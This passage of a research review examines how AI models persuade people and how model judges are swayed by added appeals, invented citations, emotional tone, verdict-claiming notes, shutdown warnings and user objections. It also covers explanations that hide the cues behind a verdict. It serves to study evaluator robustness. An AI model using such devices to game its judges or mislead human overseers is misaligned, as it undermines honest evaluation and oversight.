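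Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but claims tended to be less accurate in the most persuasive conditions. For example, when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. So participants heard at least nine inaccurate claims per conversation under the first instruction and about two under the others.

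The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones did not persuade better. The false claims don't seem to have reduced persuasion much either, which suggests few participants noticed them.

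The same experiments also tested best-of-n selection. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a participant's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model selected the one it rated most persuasive. For the open models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The selected replies contained more claims, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. For the models from major developers, the gain averaged only 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies were too similar for selection to help much.

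So replies that a model picked for their predicted effect on people did persuade new people. But the researchers had trained that reward model on changes in people's opinions. A model judge that has learned only to grade answers might pick quite different replies, which might not persuade people at all.

### Are dense claims the strongest device?

Later experiments support the idea that the number of claims matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, elite debaters, including four world champions, competed against AI persuaders in text conversations. The AI persuaders won by 4.6 points. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI persuaders to about the debaters' length and speed, the number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI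 persuaders' effect dropped by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had received extra coaching.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims predicted 75%. Participants also seemed unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

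This, together with O'Keefe and Hoeken's result for more evidence, makes packing a message with factual claims the best-supported candidate for the most persuasive device. But no experiment here added claims and changed nothing else. The instruction to use facts may have changed the quality of the arguments as well as the number of claims. Limiting the AI persuaders also made their messages shorter and gave participants more time to think of objections.

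Whether facts count as a rhetorical device is also debatable. True and relevant facts are evidence, and a listener who changes her mind after hearing twenty of them may be reasoning well. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) repeated the instruction to use facts with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on 60 of the same issues. The model made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% of them were accurate, yet it still moved opinions by 12.6 points. Persuading people with facts therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate. A speaker can still mislead listeners by leaving out the facts on the other side, but counting false claims would not reveal that.

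Even the persuasive advantage of telling models to use facts is limited to some outcomes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions. In their first study, the instruction to use facts raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it raised the share of people who signed by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. In a second study of eight strategies, using facts was the least effective at getting signatures.

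*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticizes earlier research for concentrating on public policy and on samples from the US and UK. The four large experiments here fit that description, since they all recruited people in the UK and asked about political issues or causes. A more serious problem for anyone interested in human overseers is that the participants were talking about politics, with no correct answer to find and no reward for finding errors. In the contest with the debaters, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a participant who heard 37 claims had about 23 seconds for each one, including reading the messages and writing replies. Few people could check claims at that speed. An overseer with an hour, a search engine and instructions to look for mistakes might do much better, as people did in the repetition experiments when they had to judge truth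 from the start.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment gives some idea of how wariness affects persuasion. They told one group of participants that the chatbot was an AI. They told another group the same thing, along with what it would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had instructions to hide its aim. Knowing only that it was an AI made no difference. Knowing its aim and methods halved the effect, from about 13 points to 6.3, and those participants reported arguing back more in their heads. But nearly all the chatbot's claims were accurate, so participants who resisted it were mostly discounting true statements. The experiment would also have needed a chatbot that made just as many claims, but false ones, to show whether the disclosure made people better at spotting false claims or only harder to persuade.

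## Model judges tested by adding a persuasive phrase or a flaw to a fixed answer

Model judges are convenient for experiments on persuasion because they can grade two versions of an answer in separate conversations without remembering the first, whereas a teacher would recognize an essay they had already graded. Many researchers therefore take a finished answer, add one persuasive sentence or one flaw, and see whether the verdict changes.

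### What the design can isolate

When the judge gives scores, the average change in score corresponds to the device effect. When the judge picks the better of two answers, researchers usually report the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the phrase or flaw is added. A rate of 0.70 means that 30 verdicts in 100 changed, but it doesn't show in which direction.

Some of those verdicts would have changed anyway. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six judges compare the same unaltered answers twice. In one set of 438 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, changed its verdict on 116, or 26%. An added phrase or flaw that left 74% of Haiku's verdicts on those pairs unchanged might therefore have had no effect.

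Few studies include either of two comparisons that would help. The first adds a neutral sentence about as long as the persuasive phrase, to check that the judge isn't just responding to extra text. The second adds the phrase to correct answers as well as wrong ones, to test whether the judge becomes more lenient overall or gets worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

### Seven appeals in wrong mathematics solutions

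In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues tested model judges on mathematics because persuasive wording can't make a wrong solution right. They took up to 100 problems from each of six collections, ranging from school arithmetic to college statistics, and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation. Fourteen model judges then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive sentence. The researchers wrote five such sentences for each of seven kinds of appeal.

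The main results cover four judges from 2024 or earlier (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, and the 14-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5), in 24 combinations of judge and problem collection. The last column averages the published changes over all 24 combinations.

| Appeal | Content of the added sentence | Cases where the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all 24 |
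|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The writer took care and deserves a fair return | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Consistency | The judge has scored similar work highly before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Identity | A model built for logic would naturally agree | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge is perceptive | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
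| Majority | 93% of people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The work has flaws but took great effort | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

An average taken only over the cases where an appeal raised the score will always show an increase. Over all 24 cases, appeals to majority opinion and pity lowered scores slightly, and flattery had almost no effect. Much of this is due to GPT-4o, which gave solutions lower scores for claiming majority support in all six collections, by 4.5% on average, and for appeals to authority, flattery and pity in five of the six.

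These effects are small compared with the judges' failure to penalize the errors. Without a persuasive phrase, Qwen 2.5 72B gave the wrong solutions between 3.46 and 3.64 out of 5 in five collections and 2.62 in the sixth. The most effective phrase, the consistency appeal, added about 0.13 points to an average of 3.38. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average was higher, at 4.15.

It's unclear what score the solutions deserved, though, because the judges were told to reward clarity and completeness as well as correctness. A clear solution with one slip might reasonably earn some points. The researchers also checked that the solutions were coherent, but did not label the errors themselves. Even so, a grader who had noticed that the answer was wrong would probably not have given it 3.5.

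Hwang and colleagues did not test a neutral sentence, so the ranking of the appeals is hard to interpret. Their reciprocity sentences mostly describe the solution as clear or well organized, and the judges had to reward clarity, among other things. The pity sentences concede that the solution may have shortcomings. A judge that lowers its score in response isn't necessarily immune to pity, since an author's admission of flaws is decent evidence that they exist. The ranking may therefore reflect what each sentence claims about the work more than the kind of appeal it makes.

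Every solution was also supposed to be wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the appeals would have raised the scores of correct solutions just as much. No human graders took part, so the study provides no evidence on whether any of the seven appeals would fool a mathematics teacher.

Several follow-up tests used only Qwen 2.5 14B. When this judge compared two solutions, adding a consistency appeal to one of them raised that solution's share of wins from 36% to 42%. The other solution's share fell only from 41% to 40.5%, so nearly all the new wins came from pairs that the judge had called ties. Across the six collections, a consistency appeal alone raised scores by about 2.4% and an identity appeal alone by about 1.5%, but the two together raised them by 7.8%. The appeals may reinforce each other, or the judge may respond to the amount of favorable text.

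The researchers also tried two defences on one collection. Telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion weakened some appeals, including those to consistency, but not those to identity or reciprocity. Asking it to reason step by step tended to increase the effects, because the judge included the persuasive claims in its reasoning.

### Do newer judges resist better?

Hwang and colleagues conclude that bigger models are not much better at resisting persuasion. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, raised its scores in more cases than the 8-billion-parameter version. But better or newer models may be less affected. The average scores of their newest judge, GPT-4.1 mini from 2025, changed by between −4.0% and +3.0%, and it scored the wrong solutions lower to begin with, at 2.87 on average. On the twelve biases in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average sensitivity of 35.2,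 compared with 10.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also from 2025.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports the closest test on 2026 models. For each of 300 pairs of answers, Subramanian gave the worse answer a note that claimed it had been checked against a reference solution and should win. All the judges had instructions to ignore claims about grading. The note reversed at most 2.3% of the correct verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% with the note, presumably because it treated the claim as a sign of a bad answer.

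Some cheaper judges from the same year did much worse. The note reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Subramanian also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text. The note reversed none of the correct verdicts from the best one, DReX-Max, but 49% of those from Mercury-Decide. Cheap judges are attractive for training because it may require thousands of judgments at a time.

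The note is cruder than most of Hwang's techniques because it tells the judge what to decide. The strongest 2026 models' resistance to it doesn't prove that they would also resist a sentence about past scores or the writer's careful work.

### Majorities, citations, emotions and inserted nonsense

Ye and colleagues ran a broader set of tests in 2024, on six judges from 2023 and 2024. In most of the tests, the judge compared two answers. For the majority test, they added a sentence to the judge's instructions claiming that most people preferred one answer. For the authority test, GPT-4 invented a source for an answer and attached it as a book reference, a quotation or a web address. For the sentiment test, a model rewrote an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The fallacy test used nonsense solutions like the one with the unicorn horns.

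They also measured how often each judge gave the same verdict when nothing changed. Subtracting those spontaneous changes gives a rough estimate of how many verdicts in 100 each device altered:

| Judge | Claimed majority | Invented source | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 22 | 24 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22 | 1 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 14 | 30 |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 9 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 | 31 | 5 | 34 |
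| Qwen2 72B | 19 | 13 | 34 |

Emotional tone had the largest effect on most of these judges, followed by the claimed majority. The size of that majority made little difference. The effect of invented sources varied the most, and they hardly affected GPT-4 Turbo.

GPT-4o changed about 13 in 100 verdicts when its instructions mentioned a majority opinion, but in Hwang's experiment it lowered the scores of solutions that included a claim of majority support. The tasks differed, but the location of the claim probably matters too. Instructions come from whoever runs the judge, so it is reasonable for a judge to give them more weight than praise included in an answer. If location does matter, tests that put the claim in the instructions overestimate how much an author could gain by putting it in an answer.

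Subramanian repeated some of these tests on newer judges, as did Casu and colleagues. In Subramanian's experiment, invented citations changed about 30% of verdicts for Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, even when Opus could reason first. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone reversed more than half of the verdicts. In the worst case, only 9% of GPT-5.6's verdicts stayed the same.

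Robustness rates don't show which way a verdict changed, but Casu and colleagues measured this for Haiku 4.5 and five models from 2026. When a verdict changed, it went against the rewritten answer 97% of the time for emotional rewrites and 89% of the time for invented citations. The citation result matches what Lukassen and colleagues found. An author who wanted to win over these judges would do better to avoid both.

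Older judges may have reacted differently to citations. Ye and colleagues describe judges that openly praised an answer for citing a source, even an invented one. These are case studies, so they don't show that the average judge in 2024 favored citations. If the average judge did, the bias has since reversed, and a list of devices that fool model judges could become outdated within two years.

Changing an answer's tone might also make the answer worse, as Lukassen and colleagues worried. Subramanian therefore had GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 compare every rewrite with its original, and kept only those that both models considered unchanged in substance. This barely changed the results for emotional tone. The two models often reversed their verdicts because of the tone, even though they found no difference in substance when asked.

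The audit also found that only 6% of the original rewrites with an invented quotation passed, which suggests that most of them changed what the answer claimed. Ye and colleagues had reported that quotations and book references affected judges more than web addresses did. The altered content could explain this difference, at least for quotations.

The fallacy test results need the most care to interpret because the 2024 and 2026 studies scored them in opposite ways. In 2024, Ye and colleagues counted an unchanged verdict as a success, and their judges scored between 0.917 and 0.985. The two 2026 studies inserted fallacies into the better answer, so they counted a changed verdict as a success. By that measure, Haiku 5.5 caught 97% of the fallacies and Opus 5.5 caught 93%. An unchanged verdict is correct if the fallacy was added to an answer that was already losing, but wrong if it made the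 better answer worse than the other. The figures therefore can't show whether judges improved between 2024 and 2026.

A high score on this test is also weak evidence that a judge can catch errors that are hard to find. Haiku 5.5 detects nonsense but often misses ordinary mistakes. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which of two answers is correct, it chose correctly only 70.1% of the time, while Opus 5.5 with reasoning reached 94.7%.

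Presentation seems to matter most when the judge can't check the answer. Jev 1.14, one of the better decision models in Subramanian's study, lost 12.9 percentage points of accuracy when the worse answer was the more elaborate one, but only 0.1 points when it had a reference answer. Ye and colleagues similarly found larger effects in pairs drawn from user preferences than in mathematics and science, and suggest this is because the answers in the preference pairs were closer in quality.

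### Telling the judge what its verdict will lead to

An appeal to consequences treats the results of accepting a claim as a reason to believe it, as when a student argues that his proof must be right because he will lose his scholarship if it is wrong. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested something similar by telling judges what would happen to the models whose answers they were judging.

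Three judges labelled 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. The judges were open models from 2024 and early 2025: Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The answers included harmless ones, refusals, openly harmful ones and subtly harmful ones, such as a description of dangerous chemical mixtures without safety advice. The baseline instructions told the judges only that they were helpful assistants. The other versions added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or that high-scoring models would go to millions of users.

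All three warnings tended to make judges more lenient. The researchers had expected this of the first two, but they expected the third to make judges stricter, since nobody should want to release an unsafe model to millions of people. In the largest drop the researchers highlight, DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% of subtly harmful answers from the HarmBench benchmark unsafe in the baseline, but only 23.3% after the warning about deployment to millions of users. The threat of permanent shutdown lowered the same figure by 2.3 points.

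Gupta and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because any high stakes make these judges avoid conflict. A simpler explanation is that the judges reacted to an extra paragraph about safety programs, whatever consequence it mentioned. The study didn't test this with a neutral paragraph about a safety program that mentioned no stakes. The pattern doesn't look like sympathy for the judged model or reasoning about consequences.

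The typical effect is also much smaller than the largest one. In the full published results for the two safety benchmarks, scores fell by an average of 0.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the combination of judge and warning. These averages are smaller than the 2.2 to 3.5 points given in the paper's own summary. The largest result did not carry over to the second benchmark, WildGuard, where mentioning deployment made DeepSeek-R1 slightly *stricter* on all four kinds of answer. DeepSeek-R1 ran at a setting that allows some randomness, and the study didn't measure how often its verdicts changed with identical instructions.

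The evidence that this kind of warning changes verdicts is fairly good for borderline answers and weak for others. The researchers did not test the strongest commercial models, and no one put the warning inside an answer, where an author trying to influence the judge would have to put it.

### Do a judge's reasons reveal the influence?

A human overseer could spot the problem by reading a judge's explanation if it said, for example, "I preferred this answer because an expert approved it". In Ye and colleagues' case studies, judges sometimes gave citations as a reason in this way. They also gave higher scores to answers when told that somebody had revised them, but their explanations didn't mention the revision.

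Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They gave six AI judges, all released in 2025 or earlier, 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They added an invented label after each answer, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the two labels. The judges had to choose an answer and briefly explain why.

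Swapping the dates moved GPT-4o's choices on the factual questions by 30 percentage points toward the answer with the newer date, and Claude 3 Haiku's choices on the creative texts by 71 points. Neither model's explanations ever mentioned the date. Judges also preferred answers labelled as human over ones labelled as coming from a language model, and on the factual questions they favoured "expert" answers even more. They mentioned the source in at most about 2% of their explanations. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already reported that judges' explanations leave out dates and sources.

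A newer or more expert source is sometimes a good reason to trust a factual answer, so not all the shifts are irrational. The shifts are harder to defend for creative writing. In both cases, an overseer who reads the explanations would not learn that the labels had affected the judgments.

Judges can also be swayed by cues they mention in their explanations. On the factual questions, Gemma 3 27B referred to the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On creative texts, Gemma never mentioned the dates, and its choices shifted by 31 points.

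These judges wrote only short explanations, which leave out a lot. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before its verdict, so Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for keywords suggesting that the warnings had influenced it. They report no matches in 4,560 judgments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a keyword search misses paraphrases. The search itself may also have failed, since the list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", and it would be odd for a model to discuss thousands of requests about weapons, drugs and chemicals without using either word once.

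Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied a different problem, in which a judge's explanation changes to suit a cue even though its verdict stays the same. They showed five small open models, mostly from 2024, two paraphrases of one summary, and labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older software. The judges' explanations changed a great deal when the labels changed. The reported size of this change is hard to believe, because under the paper's formula it implies that two comments on the same summaries had almost opposite meanings.

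When the researchers rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone, between 4% and 11% of verdicts shifted toward it, and about half or more of the explanations contained language that matched the added confidence. When they asked the judges to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, the shift rose to between 8% and 14%. Like Hwang's result for step-by-step reasoning, this suggests that asking a judge to explain itself can increase the effect of a persuasive cue.

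Making the judge collect its evidence first helped. It had to write notes on each summary, with exact quotations, and then assign scores using only those notes. Under this procedure, the assertive tone changed at most 2% of verdicts. In another test, the researchers gave the judges false labels and later told them the true ones. The judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the ordinary procedure, but only 5% to 22% when working from notes.

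That stability comes partly from ties. Without labels, judges working from notes called 82% to 94% of the paraphrased pairs equal, but they almost never did so under the ordinary procedure. A tie is correct for two versions of the same summary, but this result doesn't show how well the method would work when one answer is wrong and sounds better.

There is much less evidence about the reasons 2026 models give for their verdicts. In the Paris example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claimed majority and rejected it, but that is only one example of a model's explanation. Subramanian's judges returned only a verdict and a probability, so there were no reasons to check. An overseer can avoid relying on stated reasons by rerunning the judge without the suspicious sentence and comparing the verdicts, but only if someone has already noticed the sentence.

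## Model judges hearing advocates and objections

Unlike a fixed phrase pasted into an answer, an advocate can adapt to what the judge or an opponent has said. Researchers have tested model judges with one advocate, with two opposing advocates, and with users who object after the verdict.

### Fallacious debaters in 2023

In July and August 2023, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues ran the experiment reported in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* They took 100 controversial topics, such as whether declawing a cat should be illegal, from a New York Times debate series, each with two opposing claims. GPT-3.5 then had up to ten rounds to persuade a second model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

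The persuader worked under three conditions. In the first, it argued alone, with no instruction to use fallacies. In the second, a helper model rewrote its messages to include fallacies such as an ad hominem or a false dilemma. In the third, the helper rewrote them to be persuasive but fair, to check that any difference came from the fallacies rather than the extra editing.

GPT-3.5 agreed with 37% of claims when the persuader used fallacies and 29% when it argued alone. GPT-4 agreed with 67% and 37%. The fair helper did not account for the difference. GPT-4 resisted the fair version but accepted the fallacious one on 28% of claims, and did the reverse on fewer than 1%. The rates for GPT-3.5 were closer, at about 18% and 11%.

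Payandeh and colleagues report that fallacies convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often and GPT-4 69% more often. Those are relative increases, and they don't match the averages above, which imply 28% and 81%. Persuasion rates are also much lower if we count only clear moves from disagreement to agreement, which occurred in 16% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 20% for GPT-4 across all three conditions.

The helper's list of fallacies also included "false information", so some persuaders were lying. A model that accepts a lie may lack the relevant facts rather than reason badly. Because the topics were matters of opinion, the experiment could show that a model had changed its position but not that it had reached a wrong verdict.

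### Advocates in hard legal cases

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested newer models as judges, with an advocate on each side. They used 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote arguments for both sides of every case. In each trial, a model judge read the facts and one argument for each party, each written by a different advocate, and decided who should win. Several models appeared twice among the 20 judge set-ups, once with more reasoning and once with less.

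These cases have no agreed answer, so Suttle and Lillis could not count wrong verdicts. They measured how much the outcome depended on who was arguing:

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of cases that two advocates win against each other in $n$ trials. The score is 0 if each wins half and 0.5 if one always wins. Each advocate argues for either party at random, so the merits of the cases should roughly cancel out. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

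A low score can mean that a judge has formed its own view, or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had one of the lowest scores when it ran with minimal reasoning. But when Suttle and Lillis showed it a single argument against its earlier verdict, it switched sides 82% of the time. GPT-5.1 also had a fairly low score, but it switched less than 20% of the time in the same test, so only its low score looks like independent judgment.

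The number of arguments had opposite effects on different judges. The four Qwen3 set-ups sided with the advocate who made more arguments in 55% to 59% of decisions, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 43% to 45%. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, but those people heard only one side.

Arguments are also hard to count. Two research assistants agreed on the number in only one of 50 texts, so Suttle and Lillis relied on counts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also didn't vary the number of arguments while keeping everything else fixed. An advocate with one decisive point may see no need for more, so a short list can be a sign of a strong case.

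Suttle and Lillis tested whether legal content mattered by having GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 argue against copies of themselves. One copy was given only the facts, while the other was also given a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, with 51% to 68% of the wins, but only one result was statistically significant by itself. The added legal content therefore had a small effect. Rhetoric doesn't necessarily account for the rest of an advocate's success, because a capable model can work out many of the legal arguments from the facts.

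Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of a case, and say which was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, or 55.6%. That sounds moderate, but two people tossing coins would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With $p_e$ at about 0.5, the graduates' kappa is roughly 0.056/0.5, or 0.11 (0.116 exactly).

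Both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. Suttle and Lillis infer that the model judges respond to some features that the graduates didn't consider important.

This is weak evidence of a difference between people and models. GPT-4o won 44% of its comparisons with one graduate and 49% with the other, and neither figure is clearly different from 50%. The graduates also had a different task, since they predicted what would persuade someone else and never decided a case between two parties. The two graduates agreed so little that a third could easily produce another ranking.

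### Speaking first or last

Suttle and Lillis then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. This changed the winner in 11% of trials when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged and in 58% when GPT-5-nano judged with minimal reasoning. A judge that chose at random would change the winner in about half.

Of the 20 set-ups, three consistently favored the first party and five the second. GPT-5-nano was not among these eight. It chose the first party 51% of the time, so checking only for a preferred position would have missed how unreliable it was.

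Some of these verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. If a judge gives its usual verdict with probability $q$, two runs will disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided the cases without hearing arguments, it gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree up to about 15% of the time. Reversing the order changed only 11% of its verdicts, which may therefore be ordinary variation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives at most 6%, but reversing the order changed 18% of the verdicts, so order probably did matter.

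The second speaker in a live debate not only appears later on the page but also has a real advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had pairs of models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the second could answer everything the first had said, and its own closing argument went unanswered. The second debater won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings.

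Carro and colleagues also held debates in which both sides wrote each round at the same time. Neither debater could reply to the other's current argument, so the researchers could show the judge the arguments in both orders and average the results. This is impossible in a turn-taking debate, because a reply makes no sense before the argument it answers.

People may have the opposite preference. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They therefore chose the first speaker in about 60% of debates overall, and in about 70% of the 72 debates without an added cognitive bias.

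If the difference is real, a model judge and a human overseer would tend to make mistakes on different debates. But the two studies used different questions and debaters, Claude 3.5 Haiku is a single model from 2024, and the legal judges leaned in both directions. Longer debates may also weaken order effects. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that in the opening rounds the first speaker shifted the attitudes of the participating models, but this effect had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

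Carro and colleagues also found that models won more debates when they defended positions they had held beforehand. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments with their authorship hidden, it rated those against the writer's own position as clearer and more relevant. This matters for anyone who uses a judge's ratings to find persuasive arguments, because the higher-rated arguments came from the positions that lost more often.

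### Objections after a verdict

A user can also argue with the judge. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose between two answers to each of 100 prompts. Repeating the question changed only 2 of 200 verdicts, and neutrally asking the judges to reconsider changed none. The researchers then challenged the verdicts by expressing doubt, by saying that experts disagreed, or by giving reasons for a particular answer.

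In the main test, every challenge favored the answer the judge had rejected. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts overall and 74% when the challenge cited experts. These appeals to authority cut the judges' agreement with human preferences from 67% to 48%.

The design explains part of that fall. If a judge is right about two-thirds of the time and every objection opposes its verdict, about two-thirds of the objections are wrong. Across all the challenges, the judges reversed 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their correct ones, which is slightly better than chance. But more of their initial verdicts were correct, so 64% of the reversals made the result worse. A judge that reversed 74% of its verdicts at random would have fallen from 67% agreement to about 42%.

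Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a counterbalanced test, in which they chose the answer each challenge would favor without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges should have supported that verdict. The judges reversed 19% of their verdicts overall and 32% after an appeal to authority, which lowered agreement with people only from 63.7% to 60.5%.

Which test is more realistic depends on who objects. Having a reviewer comment on verdicts regardless of which answer won would resemble the counterbalanced test. Only authors whose answers lost have a reason to complain, so letting authors appeal would produce something closer to the first test.

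In the counterbalanced test, the judges chose the answer favored by a challenge 49% of the time, compared with 51% after a neutral request. They must therefore have moved away from the favored answer about as often as toward it. Perhaps they were reacting to disagreement itself, since the appeals to authority said that experts disagreed. Some of the changes didn't last. In a series of three challenges, 39% of verdicts differed from the original after the appeal to authority, but only 19% did after the researchers then gave reasons.

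The same argument can persuade a model more often when it comes from a user. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) collected multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers. They showed one model the other's answer, either side by side with its own or as a user's reply to it. Seven of the eight models accepted the other answer more often when it came as a reply. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, accepted it 86% of the time as a reply and 57% side by side. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, accepting it 38% of the time as a reply and 46% side by side.

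Kim and Khashabi also tried shorter replies. The table shows averages over the eight models.

| How the other answer appeared | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 55.7% | 31.1% | 24.6 points |
| User's reply with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 21.2 points |
| Formal reply with only the answer | 31.7% | 16.4% | 15.3 points |
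| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% | 22.0 points |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% | 17.2 points |

The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers measures how well models tell them apart. It was largest when the model compared the answers side by side. Replying with the full reasoning raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers and narrowed the gap by only a few points, so most of the harm came from models agreeing more readily in general.

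The statement "The answer should be C" was the most persuasive reply, even though it included no reasons. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, assertive style. That may be part of the explanation, but a model could also read the sentence as a correction from someone who has the answer key. The formal reply also differed in content as well as tone, because it included an instruction to consider the earlier analysis.

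In the legal experiment, Suttle and Lillis tested a similar change of format on newer models. They gave each judge an argument against its earlier verdict, either alone or as a reply to that verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, switched sides 11% of the time when it saw only the argument and 55% when the argument came as a reply. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the rate rose from 29% to 88%. But for GPT-5.1 with low reasoning, it fell from 19% to 6%, perhaps because seeing its earlier verdict made it more committed to it. Giving an objection to a fresh copy of the judge would therefore make the Claude models harder to sway, but could make GPT-5.1 easier to sway.

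### Does a reply from the other side help?

Debate is used in the hope that an honest opponent will expose a misleading argument. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested a setup in which the advocates could not reply to each other. One copy of a model calmly explained the correct answer to a question, such as whether sharks can get cancer. A second copy defended a false answer with confidence and emotion, and a third decided which was right.

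All five models tested, which had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. Confident errors were generally least common when the limit on each answer was between 90 and 120 words. At higher limits, some models got worse and others stayed about the same.

The advocate for the false answer was always the emotional one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an emotional style from the appeal of a popular misconception. A fairer test would also have included a calm advocate for the false answer and an emotional one for the truth.

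Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) offer better evidence on replies in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, because they tested how people judge claims with and without an opposing advocate. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge 121 factual claims about the disease. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for a side chosen at random.

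Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The consultancy average hides two very different results, which appear when the published figures are regrouped by whether the consultant was right:

| Who advised the participant | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| A consultant arguing for a falsehood | 61% | 37% |
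| Two opposing debaters | 63% | 70% |

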